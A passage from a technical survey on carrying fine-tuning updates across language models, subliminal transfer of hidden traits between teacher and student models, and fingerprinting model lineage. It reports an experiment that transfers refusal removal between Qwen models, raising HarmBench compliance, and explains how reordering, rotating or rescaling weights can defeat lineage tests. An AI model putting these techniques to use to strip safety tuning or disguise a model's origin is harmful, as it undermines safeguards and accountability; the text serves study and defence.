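Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models*, leave every entry of the task vector where it is and delete the harmful ones. Their method, GradFix, computes the new base's gradient on a few labelled examples. Each example votes on whether a weight should rise or fall, and an entry of the task vector survives only if its sign agrees with the majority. If g is the gradient and α the strength of the update, the loss changes by approximately

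−α Σ |g_i| |τ_i|

summed over the surviving entries. This is never positive, so a small enough step should lower the loss, provided the votes gave the right signs.

In the toy example, GradFix would keep none of the task vector. On the new base, the first output weight needs to decrease, but the task vector has a zero there, and its −2 falls on a weight whose gradient is zero. Masking can delete a misplaced entry but can't move it to the right unit.

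GradFix nevertheless worked better than TransFusion. With one labelled example per class, it raised a CLIP model's average over five tasks from 54.4% to 64.5%, while TransFusion reached 55.7%. Rinaldi and colleagues also moved updates from T5 v1.1 to FLAN-T5, an instruction-tuned model, using 50 examples per class. The average over five language tasks rose from 43.5% to 58.5%, compared with 42.1% for plain addition.

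A random vector with the same mean and spread as the task vector, masked in the same way, scored only 54.8% on the image tasks, so the old update contains something useful. A variant that kept only the size of each entry in the task vector and took every sign from the new model's gradient scored 64.2%, almost the same as GradFix. The old update may therefore mainly indicate which weights to change and by how much, while the labelled examples supply the direction.

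The paper concludes the opposite, that directions carry over but sizes do not. Its evidence is that accuracy stayed near that of the untouched base when the update was scaled by a mask based on the hyperbolic tangent of the product of each task-vector entry and a reference value. But fine-tuning took 2,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, so few weights can have moved by more than about 0.02. Even when the reference was the new model's own task vector, the mask would have been at most about 0.0004. It would have removed nearly the whole update, so the low accuracy is weak evidence about whether sizes carry over.

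### Defining the update by its effect

The methods so far need two models with matrices of the same shape. Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *Transporting Task Vectors across Different Architectures without Training*, dropped that requirement with a method called Theseus. It treats a layer's update as a rule: when the input has this pattern, change the output in that direction. Theseus runs both bases on the same examples and solves two Procrustes problems per layer, one that maps A's input activations to B's and one that does the same for outputs. Calling these maps R_in and R_out, the new update is

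τ_B = R_outᵀ τ_A R_in

Suppose the update reads A's first input coordinate and writes to A's second output coordinate. If the maps send these to B's third input coordinate and first output coordinate, the new update reads from and writes to those instead. The maps can be rectangular, so B can be wider or narrower than A.

Theseus raised a wider CLIP model's average over eight tasks from 58.8% to 64.6% with one batch of 32 examples, and to 69.5% with 50 batches. Full fine-tuning reached 90.4%. Sending a random update through the learned maps added less than half a point, so the maps alone did not produce the improvement.

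For language tasks, Rinaldi and colleagues moved updates from T5-3B to the smaller T5-Large, froze the resulting model and trained only a final classifier on top. With 20 batches, the moved update raised average accuracy from 57.9% to 79.9%. With 100 batches, the gain was only 4 points, because the classifier on the unmodified model had closed most of the gap.

#### Gradients on the output side

Son, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer*, changed one of the two maps. Under ordinary gradient descent, each training step changes a weight matrix by

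−η gᵀx

where x is the layer's input, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to its output, both written as rows, and η is the learning rate. A task vector is a sum of such products. Its input side is therefore made of activations and its output side of gradients, and their method, BiCo, fits R_out to gradients instead of activations.

BiCo raised the average over eight tasks from 62.2% to 80.0% when transferring fine-tuned behaviour between two CLIP models of the same shape, with five labelled examples per class. Theseus reached 68.9%, GradFix 70.8% and TransFusion 63.7%, while plain addition at full strength lowered the average to 54.2%.

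#### Fitting a new update

Rinaldi, Panariello and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Rebasin to Functional Transfer Across Heterogeneous Transformers*, stopped moving weights altogether. Their method, Ariadne, constructs a new update for B:

1. Pair each block of B (an attention layer with its feed-forward layer) with the block of A at the same relative depth.
2. Run A's base, A's fine-tuned version and B's base on the same inputs, and record the residual stream after each block.
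3. Find the Procrustes map Q from A's base activations S_base to B's.
4. Compute the desired change in B's stream, D = (S_tuned − S_base)Q.
5. Change the last feed-forward matrix of B's block so that its output shifts by about D. Ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large weights, gives the answer in one step.

D is the same whichever equivalent set of weights represents A. Rescaling or reordering A's hidden units leaves the stream unchanged, and rotating the stream by O changes the best map from Q to OᵀQ, which cancels the rotation. However, the penalty in the last step depends on how B's hidden units are scaled, so two equivalent copies of B could receive different updates.

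The fit also counts some changes more than once, because the residual stream after a late block still carries the changes that earlier blocks made, and each block of B adds them again. Tuning the strength of the added changes on validation data can partly offset this overcounting.

Ariadne still did much better than its predecessors when the models differed in depth. Moving updates from a 12-block CLIP model to a 24-block one, Ariadne raised the average from 73.9% to 84.5%, while BiCo reached 77.1% and Theseus 75.6%. In the other direction, Ariadne gained 12.0 points, BiCo gained 1.1 and Theseus gained nothing.

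On language models, the benefit varied by skill. Moving an instruction-following update from Qwen2.5 0.5B to the 1.5B model raised the larger model's score from 25.4 to 43.5. Moving a mathematics update from a 1.5B model to a 3B one raised accuracy on school problems only from 73.9% to 75.1%.

### A little fine-tuning on the new base

A team with labelled examples could train the new base on them instead. This table compares the two options on image tasks. Its rows come from different experiments, so they are not comparable with one another.

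| Method and examples | New base | Plain addition | Carried update | Fine-tuned on the same examples | Fully fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned rotation, 100 per task | 51.8% | 51.5% | 71.9% | 72.9% | – |
| GradFix, 1 per class | 54.4% | 54.8% | 64.5% | 59.9% | 94.7% |
| GradFix, larger model, 50 per class | 58.5% | 59.0% | 74.3% | 75.3% | 95.3% |
| Theseus, 5 per class | 57.7% | 53.8% | 61.7% | 67.2% | 92.9% |
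| BiCo, 5 per class | 57.7% | 53.8% | 78.5% | 67.2% | 92.9% |

Plain addition looks harmless in the GradFix rows because the researchers tuned its strength, and a strength near zero barely changes the new base. In the last two rows, fine-tuning was limited to one step to match the computation BiCo uses. That step beat Theseus, and more steps might have narrowed BiCo's lead.

Carrying a fine-tuning update over to a new base model makes most sense when labels are scarce or the original data is gone, for instance because of privacy rules. A developer that still has its refusal examples would probably do better to repeat the safety tuning on the new model.

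### Has anyone carried refusal across?

Nearly all of these experiments measure task accuracy. The exception is a test of Ariadne in which Rinaldi and colleagues transferred the removal of refusals between two sizes of Qwen2.5 Instruct. They started from versions that had almost stopped refusing, and measured how often the target model failed to refuse harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark.

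| Target model | Unchanged | Theseus | BiCo | Ariadne |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, update from 0.5B | 27.9% | 27.5% | 35.0% | 67.9% |
| 0.5B, update from 1.5B | 54.2% | 52.1% | 54.6% | 67.5% |

Accuracy on a set of science questions fell by 2.7 points in the larger model and 1.3 in the smaller, so the update did not ruin either model. The result suggests a risk of misuse, because someone who has removed the refusals from one open model may be able to remove them from another without training it.

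The drop in refusals is much weaker evidence that safety tuning would survive the same transfer. Refusals are easily lost, even through the harmless fine-tuning that Farn and colleagues studied. Transferring an unrelated update, such as the mathematics one, would show how much of the drop was specific to the original update. Installing refusal is also harder than removing it, because the model has to refuse harmful requests and still answer harmless ones.

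Related work on safety does not cover this case. Poppi et al. and Abu Shairah et al. moved single safety directions between models, far less than a whole update. *SafeGene* (2026) reuses a safety adapter on models already fine-tuned for other tasks, adjusting only the adapter's strength in each layer, but it does so within a family of compatible architectures.

High task accuracy after a transfer would not show that safety behaviour had transferred too. BiCo's best result between models of the same shape recovered 58% of the gain from full fine-tuning. That is useful in a classifier, but a model that regained 58% of its refusals would be unsafe, since an attacker can keep trying until a request gets through. Partial transfer may also hurt safety more than other skills, as happened when Hu and colleagues mixed a small share of base weights into Gemma.

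The examples used to fit the maps also matter. When Son and colleagues drew all 100 of BiCo's examples from a single class, average accuracy fell from 76.5% to 66.0%. When they drew them from half the classes, it fell to 70.3%. If the examples leave out a type of harmful request, a transferred safety update could likewise fail on that type, and an average over ordinary tasks would not reveal the failure.

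A direct test would transfer a safety-tuning update to a separately trained base model that has had no safety tuning. It would then count how many harmful requests the model answers, how many harmless requests it refuses and how many jailbreaks succeed, including on types of request absent from the fitting examples. Comparing these counts with those for a random update of equal norm, and for the new base after brief fine-tuning on the fitting examples, would show whether the original update contributed anything.

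## How identical models respond to further training

Adding a task vector to a reordered copy of its base model fails because the vector's entries are applied to the wrong units. Training the copy on data avoids this problem because the gradients are computed from the copy's own weights. But two models that behave identically could still respond differently to the same fine-tuning, depending on which symmetry relates them and which optimiser trains them. If they do, the fine-tuning might weaken the effects of safety tuning faster in one model than in the other.

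### Which symmetries survive a training step

An optimiser *commutes* with a transformation of the weights if training a transformed copy gives the same result as training the original and transforming it afterwards. Two equivalent models then stay equivalent after every step if they see the same examples in the same order.

Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, scaled by a learning rate, from the weights. If a copy of a network has a layer's units reordered, its gradient is reordered in the same way, so after training the copy is still a reordered version of the original. Adam applies the same rule to each weight separately, so it commutes with reordering too. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, adds that Adam commutes with sign flips, because the size of its steps doesn't depend on a gradient's sign.

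A rotation R turns the gradient ∇ into R∇, so a step of gradient descent gives

Rθ − ηR∇ = R(θ − η∇)

which is the ordinary result, rotated. Adam fails here because it scales each weight's step separately, which is also how it comes to favour some axes of the residual stream. *Adam Exploits ℓ∞-geometry of Loss Landscape via Coordinate-wise Adaptivity* (2024) proves both results.

Neither gradient descent nor Adam keeps a rescaled copy of a network equivalent to the original. If a weight in the copy is c times as large, its gradient is 1/c times as large. To stay equivalent, the copy would have to move that weight c times as far as the original does. Gradient descent moves it 1/c times as far, and Adam moves it about the same distance.

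| Difference between the two copies | After the same gradient descent | After the same training with Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Order of units | Still equivalent | Still equivalent |
| Signs of units, where allowed | Still equivalent | Still equivalent |
| Rotation | Still equivalent | Different |
| Scale | Different | Different |

Singh shows that Muon and Shampoo, which treat a weight matrix as a whole, commute with rotations inside an attention head, while RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor do not. All of these results assume exact arithmetic. On a real computer, adding numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum, so even reordered copies may drift apart slightly.

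### A worked training step

Attention heads, SwiGLU layers and LoRA adapters all multiply weights together, and the simplest such product is m = ba. Let a = b = 1, and let the loss rise at a rate of 1 as m rises. By the chain rule, the gradient for a is b and the gradient for b is a. One step of gradient descent lowers both weights to 1 − η, so m becomes

(1 − η)² = 1 − 2η + η²

For a small learning rate, m changes by about −2η.

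Now rescale the weights to b = 3 and a = 1/3. Their product is still 1, but the gradient for a is now 3 and the gradient for b is 1/3. The same step gives

(3 − η/3)(1/3 − 3η) = 1 − 9.11η + η²

so m falls more than four times as far. An Adam-like step, which moves each factor by η, changes m by about −2η before rescaling and −3.33η afterwards. For a general factor c, the changes are −η(c² + 1/c²) with gradient descent and −η(c + 1/c) with the Adam-like step.

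The gap matters more over many steps. Suppose m stands for the strength of a model's refusals, and further fine-tuning keeps pushing it down with the same unit gradient. With η = 0.01, m falls below half its original value after this many steps:

| Starting weights | Gradient descent | Adam-like steps |
|---|---|---|
| a = 1, b = 1 | 35 | 30 |
| a = 1/3, b = 3 | 6 | 16 |

Any test of the two models before fine-tuning would give identical results.

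Real models are rarely so unbalanced. With the largest imbalance that *Same Function, Different Gradients* found in public checkpoints, a gradient step in the toy product would be only about 6% larger. But in 66 audits of attention layers, deliberate rescaling made the first-order change in the heads' products 10 to 23 times as large at the same learning rate. This dependence on scale remained even when AdamW (a common variant of Adam) kept its record of past gradients, correctly converted to the new scale.

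Some training methods also cap each example's gradient to limit its influence. Rescaling changed whether the cap applied for a median of 20.8% of examples, so two equivalent models can effectively learn from different parts of the same data.

### Measuring the divergence

Singh trained pairs of equivalent networks, which is the closest measurement to the question about safety tuning, though none of the networks had safety tuning. Each pair consisted of a two-layer transformer learning addition modulo 47 and a copy with the queries and keys of each head rotated. Singh also trained control pairs whose weights differed by a random change of about one ten-millionth, to see how far tiny errors alone can make two runs diverge.

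After one step with Adam, the rotated pair's outputs differed about 10,000 times as much as the control pair's. By the end of training, the query–key products of the rotated pair's heads differed by 56%. Rotation leaves that product unchanged, so Adam had trained the two networks to compute attention differently. With SGD, the rotated pair stayed as close as the control pair.

The practical effect was smaller. Singh also trained pairs of equivalent LoRA adapters on text. With Adam, they diverged from the first update, but their losses on new text stayed within 0.0008 of each other. Averaging two rotated networks trained from scratch on text raised the loss by 0.052, even after aligning them with the best rotation, while averaging copies fine-tuned from GPT-2 did not raise it. These results suggest that rotation alone would make little difference to ordinary fine-tuning. But the losses are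 averaged over ordinary text, so a model's refusals could change without affecting them.

A direct test would be to make reordered, rotated and rescaled copies of one safety-tuned model, fine-tune them all on the same harmless data, and record how many harmful requests each one answers during training. The reordered copy should behave almost exactly like the original, so it would serve as a useful control. If the rescaled copy stopped refusing much sooner than the original, the results of testing how well safety tuning withstands fine-tuning would apply only to the exact file tested. A developer would then need to repeat the test after any compression step that rescales the weights.

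### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Further training can also give a model traits that nobody put in the data. Cloud et al. (2025) told a language model to love owls, had it write lists of numbers, and removed anything that referred to owls. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on the lists, and the copy began to name owls as its favourite animal. This effect is called *subliminal learning*. The model that writes the data is the *teacher*, and the model that trains on it is the *student*.

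The effect extends to skills as well as preferences. *Beyond Owls* (2026) describes a teacher that had learned to count letters and then answered general instructions. A student trained on those answers became better at counting letters. Kitkana and Arora (2026) point out in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* that a student could inherit misalignment from outputs that look entirely safe.

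#### The shared-start theorem

Cloud et al. proved that some transfer is to be expected when teacher and student start from the same weights. The main idea takes only a few lines. Let d be the small change that one gradient step on the trait makes to the teacher's weights. On an input x, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J(x)d, where the matrix J(x) describes how the output responds to each weight. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

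s = η Σ J(x)ᵀJ(x)d

summed over the inputs. The dot product of the two changes is

s · d = η Σ ‖J(x)d‖²

which can't be negative. The student therefore never moves away from the teacher. Because d points in the direction that lowers the teacher's loss on the trait, the student's step also lowers that loss, or at worst leaves it unchanged to first order. The inputs can be about anything.

Suppose a model's number output is w₁ and its liking for owls is w₁ + w₂. Training a teacher to like owls raises both weights, so its number output rises too. A student that copies the higher number raises its own w₁ and also comes to like owls slightly more. But in a second model, where the liking for owls is w₂ − w₁, copying the same number would make the model like owls slightly less.

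The theorem covers a single small step, so Kitkana and Arora tested what happens over a full training run. Their teacher was a small network with ten outputs for handwritten digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The student started from the same weights and learned to copy only the spare outputs on images of random noise. It still classified 55% of real digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing.

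The student's gradient and the gradient for recognising digits were slightly aligned on 78% of steps, with an average cosine of 0.0075. When Kitkana and Arora removed the shared component at each step, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student copied the spare outputs as well as before. This is good evidence that the theorem's mechanism continues beyond the first step, at least in a small network.

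#### The failures across models

Cloud et al. found no transfer when teacher and student came from different base models. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. With a Qwen2.5 7B teacher that favoured cats in its answers, a student from the same model named cats as its favourite 67.7% of the time, up from 2.0%. In students from four other sizes of Qwen2.5, the rate changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points.

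Differences in the order of the units cannot by themselves explain these failures, although they do make plain addition of a task vector fail. Suppose the student started from π(θ), a reordered copy of the teacher's starting weights θ. The teacher's number lists would be the same, since they depend only on its outputs. Gradient descent and Adam both commute with reordering, so training from π(θ) gives a reordered copy of the student trained from θ. The student trained from θ acquires the trait, so its reordered copy does too, to the same degree. With a LoRA adapter, whose starting values are random, this holds on average over random seeds.

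The theorem therefore still applies if the two models' starting weights differ only in the order of their units. Rotation and rescaling are less clear-cut, because Adam can take a rotated or rescaled student along a different path. But separately trained models also compute different functions, and they may differ in how they link number lists to owls.

### Transfer without a shared start

In a much larger study, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (October 2026), Tang, Anand and Paulo found that subliminal learning doesn't require a shared start. They used families of small language models that differ in known ways. They fine-tuned teachers to complete sentences such as "My favorite animal is the" with a chosen animal, then had them continue lists of random numbers. Each student trained on 10,000 of these lists. A control student trained on lists from the same base model without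 the preference.

The models in a published Pythia set were supposed to differ only in their starting weights. When Tang and colleagues compared the checkpoints, they found that after one training step the weights were identical to those of the original model, so all the models had started from the same weights. They retrained two models from new random weights as replacements.

The table shows the share of students in the study that gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than every control for the same pair of models did. It also shows how many percentage points higher those students' probabilities were than their own controls'. The Pythia models have 160 million parameters except in the size comparison, and the OLMo models have about a billion.

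| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Pythia, same start, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Pythia, different start, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Pythia, different start and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo, same start, different training text | 37% | 2.1 | 13.5 |
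| OLMo, different start, same training text | 48% | 3.4 | 14.1 |
| OLMo, different start and training text | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
| Pythia 160M and 410M | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Every row is far above chance. For Pythia models with a different start and data order, 5,010 of 26,879 students beat every control. When Tang and colleagues randomly shuffled the student and control labels, the count exceeded 586 only 5% of the time.

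Transfer is still much stronger within one model. Sharing starting weights also raised transfer of the dog preference by about 7 points on average in Pythia, but made no detectable difference in OLMo. Shared starting weights do not guarantee strong transfer, however. Tang and colleagues retrained Pythia 160M from its original starting weights, with the same data order and the same version of the training software. Transfer between this model and the original was only about as strong as between models with different data orders.

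These results help explain the earlier failures. Tang and colleagues tried ten teachers and at least 30 training recipes for most pairs of models, yet most students taught by a different model did not beat every control. A test with one recipe could easily miss transfer between different models. Transfer also depends on which model is the teacher. Across checkpoints from a single training run, its strength was close to the product of two numbers, one for how well the teacher checkpoint teaches and one for how well the student checkpoint learns. A failed test may therefore reflect a poor teacher or a poor student, and be weak evidence about other pairs.

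#### Limits of the evidence

The study is strong evidence that transfer between separately trained models can occur, but weaker evidence about how much to expect in practice. The medians in the table cover only the students that beat every control. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability. The models are small, have no chat training, and learned harmless preferences for animals, trees and colours.

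The teachers also wrote unusually short lists. The typical dog-loving Pythia teacher averaged 1.9 numbers per list, compared with 12.8 for the untuned model. A list's shortness alone can't indicate which animal the teacher prefers, and in the two cases where transfer between models was large enough to check, no other animal rose by more than 0.1 points. But the main comparisons of size and architecture used only dogs, which were already one of the most likely answers in these models. Training students on a cat-loving teacher's lists would show how much of the rise in "dog" depended on the teacher.

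Tang and colleagues also tested a richer form of training, in which the student writes ordinary text and learns from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word. Preferences transferred between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. This transfer is easier to explain, because the probabilities include those for the animal's name. In a variant that kept only the teacher's ten most likely words, removing animal names from the training signal left almost no transfer from Pythia 160M to 410M, though some transfer remained within a single model.

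Using a student with a different base model from the teacher's probably reduces the risk that the student inherits a hidden trait, but does not eliminate it. Reordering the student's units would not reduce the risk.

### Rival accounts of what carries the trait

Blank and colleagues argue that the student mostly learns a *steering vector*, a direction added to its activations. They measured how an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's activations. Removing that shift while the teacher wrote its lists prevented nearly all the transfer. When they added the shift without giving the instruction, the teacher's lists still passed on the preference. Fine-tuning gave the student a similar shift, and undoing that shift removed more than half the effect.

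On this account, the vector makes the model talk about cats and also changes its choice of numbers in ways peculiar to that model. Filtering removes the talk of cats from the data but leaves the changes in numbers, so a student with different peculiarities can't recover the vector. This fits the argument about reordering, since a reordered copy has a reordered vector with the same effect on numbers. It fits less well with transfer between Pythia and OLMo, unless the two models share some of those effects on numbers.

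In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), Hadley and Gultepe attribute the link between animals and numbers to accidental connections in the weights. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy model as both teacher and student. The student's preference for the animal rose 1.9 times as much as it did without the noise in Gemma 2B, and 1.3 times as much in Llama 3.1 8B. Noise should have weakened the link if it depended on meaning.

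Accidental connections would explain why a shared start helps, but Hadley and Gultepe say that a shared start is required, which the results of Tang and colleagues contradict. The noise may also have made the student easier to change in general. Giving teacher and student different noise would test this. If transfer remained just as strong, the new accidental connections could not have caused the increase.

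The two accounts also differ on what the student learns. Hadley and Gultepe found that students imitate a steering vector when that vector gave the teacher its trait, but not when an instruction did. The disagreement may come partly from the choice of vector. Blank and colleagues used the shift that the instruction itself caused, while Hadley and Gultepe used a vector computed from prompts such as "Tell me about cat". A student could imitate the first vector without imitating the second.

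Blank and colleagues also concluded that transfer in language models needs an adaptive optimiser such as Adam, because a few very large gradients dominate the updates in plain SGD. Tang and colleagues, however, obtained transfer with SGD using a learning rate several hundred times higher than Adam's. Gradient sizes in a LoRA adapter depend partly on how the scale is divided between its two matrices, so SGD failing with one division and one learning rate is weak evidence that it fails in general. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that transfer weakened or disappeared when the system prompt differed between training and testing.

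It is also unclear whether students acquire a preference or only a tendency to think of the animal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that experiments with teachers that like the animal cannot distinguish the two. Blank and colleagues report that their students never name cats as their least favourite animal, which suggests a real preference. A teacher that hates cats would be a better test. If its students started to name cats as their favourite, a teacher trained to avoid a dangerous subject might likewise make its students think of the subject without teaching them to avoid it.

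## Tracing and protecting models whose weights have been re-encoded

Hidden traits pass most easily between models that share a base, so anyone who trains a model on another model's outputs has reason to check whether the two are related. Ancestry also matters when someone finds a flaw in an open base model, such as a backdoor or a reliable jailbreak. All the model's descendants then need retesting, and a developer who recalls the model has to find them first. Public repositories hold many fine-tuned, compressed and merged checkpoints with poor records of their origin.

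People can use lineage to choose which models to retest, but not to predict the results. A descendant may have lost the flaw, and it may also no longer refuse requests that the original refused, as happened when Farn and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on harmless data. A good safety evaluation of a base model therefore doesn't show that its descendants are safe. Tests of weight lineage would also class a student trained from fresh weights on a teacher's outputs as unrelated to the teacher, even if it has copied the teacher's faults.

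### Why plain similarity fails

The simplest test of lineage is the cosine between two models' lists of weights. The toy network f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) + 3·ReLU(−x) has the weights (1, −1, 2, 3). Swapping its two hidden units gives a copy with the weights (−1, 1, 3, 2) and the same outputs, but its cosine with the original is only 10/15, or 0.67. Lowering the original's last weight from 3 to 1 changes the output for every negative input, yet the altered network has a higher cosine with the original, 0.88.

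In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) found the same effect in language models. They shuffled the hidden units in the feed-forward layers of the official chat or instruction-tuned versions of four base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model's cosine similarity to its base model fell by between 0.934 and 0.993. After the shuffle, the similarity between Llama 2 Chat and Llama 2 was at most 0.007, lower than the 0.089 between Llama 2 and OpenLLaMA, an independently trained model with the same architecture.

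Outputs are also an unreliable guide to whether one model descends from another. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found in *Independence Tests for Language Models* that the next-token probabilities of CodeLlama, a descendant of Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2's than those of two independently trained models did.

### Testing for independent starts

Zhu and colleagues instead test the hypothesis that two models began training from independent random weights. Their test gives a *p-value*, the probability of seeing evidence at least this strong if the hypothesis is true.

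The test relies on permutation symmetry. Random initialisation treats all the hidden units of a layer alike, and both gradient descent and Adam commute with reordering. Every order of the finished units was therefore equally likely, and if two models started independently, unit 1 of one has no special reason to resemble unit 1 of the other. The test proceeds as follows:

1. In each feed-forward layer, compute the cosine between every unit of model A and every unit of model B, using the rows of the up-projection matrix.
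2. Solve the linear assignment problem to give each unit i a partner π(i).
3. Measure how well the partners' numbers follow the units' own numbers, using Spearman's rank correlation.
4. Convert the correlation into a p-value, and combine the layers' p-values with a standard formula known as Fisher's method.

For h units, the correlation is

r = 1 − 6 Σ (π(i) − i)² / (h(h² − 1))

With four units, the partners (1, 2, 4, 3) give r = 0.8 and the partners (3, 1, 4, 2) give r = 0. A feed-forward layer of Llama 2 7B has 11,008 units, so even a correlation of 0.05 has a p-value below one in ten million.

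The researchers ran this test on all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture. It gave extremely small p-values for all 69 related pairs, including the pair of Llama 2 and Llemma, even though Llemma had trained on a further 750 billion tokens. A version of the test also confirmed that Miqu 70B, a leaked model from Mistral, derives from Llama 2 70B.

#### When someone shuffles the units

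Shuffling a model's units after fine-tuning it defeats this test. The assignment step may still find every unit's true partner, but the test uses only the partners' index numbers, which are now in random order.

Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second test for layers that have both a gate and an up-projection. They run the two models on the same text and match the units twice, once by gate signals and once by up-projection signals. The test statistic is the correlation between the two lists of matches. Shuffling the units changes both lists in the same way, because each unit's gate and up-projection must move together. For example, if both lists for a shuffled copy are (3, 1, 4, 2), the correlation is 1.

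This test withstood a fairly strong attack. The researchers replaced each feed-forward layer of Vicuna, a descendant of Llama 2, with a layer twice as wide and trained it from scratch to imitate the original. The test still detected the relationship in all 32 layers. It also works between models of different sizes, and identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta probably used to build Llama 3.2 3B.

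But the second test has no guaranteed false-positive rate. Separately trained networks can learn similar units, which is why matching them lowers loss barriers. The two matchings could therefore agree even if the networks share no ancestry. The first test avoids this problem because similar units would still be in unrelated positions.

The most relevant control is a pair of models with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo architecture, trained on the same data in different orders and from different random initial weights.

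| Training tokens | Order test, by weights | Order test, by activations | Gate–up test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.641 | 0.119 | 0.809 |
| 1 billion | 0.789 | 0.483 | 0.443 |
| 10 billion | 0.707 | 0.277 | 0.343 |
| 18 billion | 0.819 | 0.141 | 0.027 |

The value of 0.027 may be chance, since at least one of four independent p-values would be that low about 10% of the time. But it would also be expected if the two models' units were growing more alike. The control stopped at 18 billion tokens, less than 1% of what Llama 2 trained on. The gate–up test behaved like a true p-value across the 141 unrelated Llama-architecture pairs, which is reassuring, but most of those models came from different teams and were trained on different data. Training the OLMo pair for longer would show whether the test can mistake similar training for shared descent.

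### Fingerprints that cancel the re-encoding

Other methods avoid matching units by measuring quantities that re-encoding leaves unchanged. Thakur and Khoury start from the product of a feed-forward layer's output and input matrices, M = W_out W_in. Permuting the units doesn't change this product, since (W_outPᵀ)(PW_in) = M, and neither does rescaling individual units. In the toy network the product is 2·1 + 3·(−1) = −1, and it is also −1 in the swapped and rescaled copies.

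The products from unrelated models have something in common, because training gives layers with a residual connection a component along the identity matrix I. The method removes that component. If the stream has d dimensions, the *centred residual signature* is

R = M − (tr(M)/d) I

scaled to length 1. The lineage score pairs up the layers of the two models and averages the cosines between their signatures. A suspect counts as related if it scores above every model in a reference set of independent ones. In small GPT-2-style models, centring lowered the average similarity between unrelated models from 0.027 to 0.0015.

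The chat version of Llama 2 7B scored 0.995 against the base model, Vicuna scored 0.996 and CodeLlama 0.336, while seven independent models all scored below 0.001. Shuffling hidden units changed the score by less than one ten-millionth. Matching the units with an extended version of Ainsworth and colleagues' method separated related from unrelated models equally well, but took 76 times as long on the GPT-2-style models.

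*SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) compares two models using their attention weights. It takes the largest singular values of W_QᵀW_K and the largest eigenvalues of W_QW_Kᵀ in the first eight layers, normalises each list, and sums the absolute differences between the models. An invertible change S inside a head turns W_QW_Kᵀ into S(W_QW_Kᵀ)S⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues, and leaves W_QᵀW_K unchanged. Rotating the residual stream also preserves both sets of values.

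In the main comparison, descendants of Llama 2 7B and Qwen2.5 7B were less than 21 away from their base models, and unrelated models were more than 34 away. The method's threshold of 24 lies between the two groups. The margin is thinner for compressed models, since one heavily pruned descendant of Llama 2 was 23.3 away from its base.

#### Two gaps in the invariance

The centred signature depends on the coordinates of the residual stream. Reordering those coordinates throughout the model turns M into PMPᵀ, which should have almost no similarity to M. When Zhang and colleagues made this change to OPT-1.3B, its output scores moved by less than 0.0001. Thakur and Khoury acknowledge that rotating the stream would defeat their method, but argue that the learned gains of the normalisation steps rule this out in common models. However, the gains can be reordered along with the coordinates, and *QuaRot*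 shows how to fold them into neighbouring matrices before a rotation, so someone could hide a copy by either reordering or rotating the stream.

Someone can also disguise a model by rescaling its gains, which changes both fingerprints. Halving one gain and doubling every weight that reads the same coordinate leaves the model's function exactly the same. Suppose W_QᵀW_K has singular values 6 and 6, one for each coordinate, which normalise to (0.71, 0.71). Doubling the query and key weights for the first coordinate changes the values to 24 and 6, which normalise to (0.97, 0.24). A tester can remove this disguise by folding each model's gains into its matrices before computing any fingerprint.

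### Layer profiles and patterns of activity

Some fingerprints reduce each weight matrix to a single number. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) compute the norm of every matrix and correlate the layer-by-layer profiles of two models. On more than 110 pairs, the score distinguished independent models, models from the same series and models with a shared base. Models from the same series, such as Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, share a developer and a training method but not necessarily any weights. If one of them were recalled, counting the other as related could be a false positive.

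Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, use the standard deviation of each attention matrix in much the same way. They accuse Huawei of deriving its Pangu Pro MoE model from Qwen2.5 14B, citing an average correlation of 0.927 between the two models' profiles. Most other pairs they compared fell between 0.3 and 0.7, though some within the Qwen family reached about 0.9. The correlation is a reason to investigate, but it is weak evidence of copying because unrelated models can also have similar profiles. Comparing individual units or full spectra would provide stronger evidence.

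Layer profiles are also easy to disguise. Doubling all the queries in one layer and halving its keys changes the profile without changing the function the model computes. Yoon and colleagues normalise each profile as a whole, which removes a scaling factor shared by all layers but not factors that differ between layers.

*FNF* (Liu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) borrows a method from brain imaging. It runs two models on ten Wikipedia passages, extracts from each model 64 groups of coordinates that tend to be active together, and correlates the activity of each group in one model with that of each group in the other, token by token. The score is the largest of these 4,096 correlations. Llama 2 and its chat version scored 0.949. The largest of so many correlations will tend to be high even for unrelated models, so the score needs a baseline from such models. This method too is meant to recognise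 members of a family, such as Qwen models of different sizes.

The table shows how the tests respond to exact re-encodings. Some of the entries come from experiments and others follow from the formulas.

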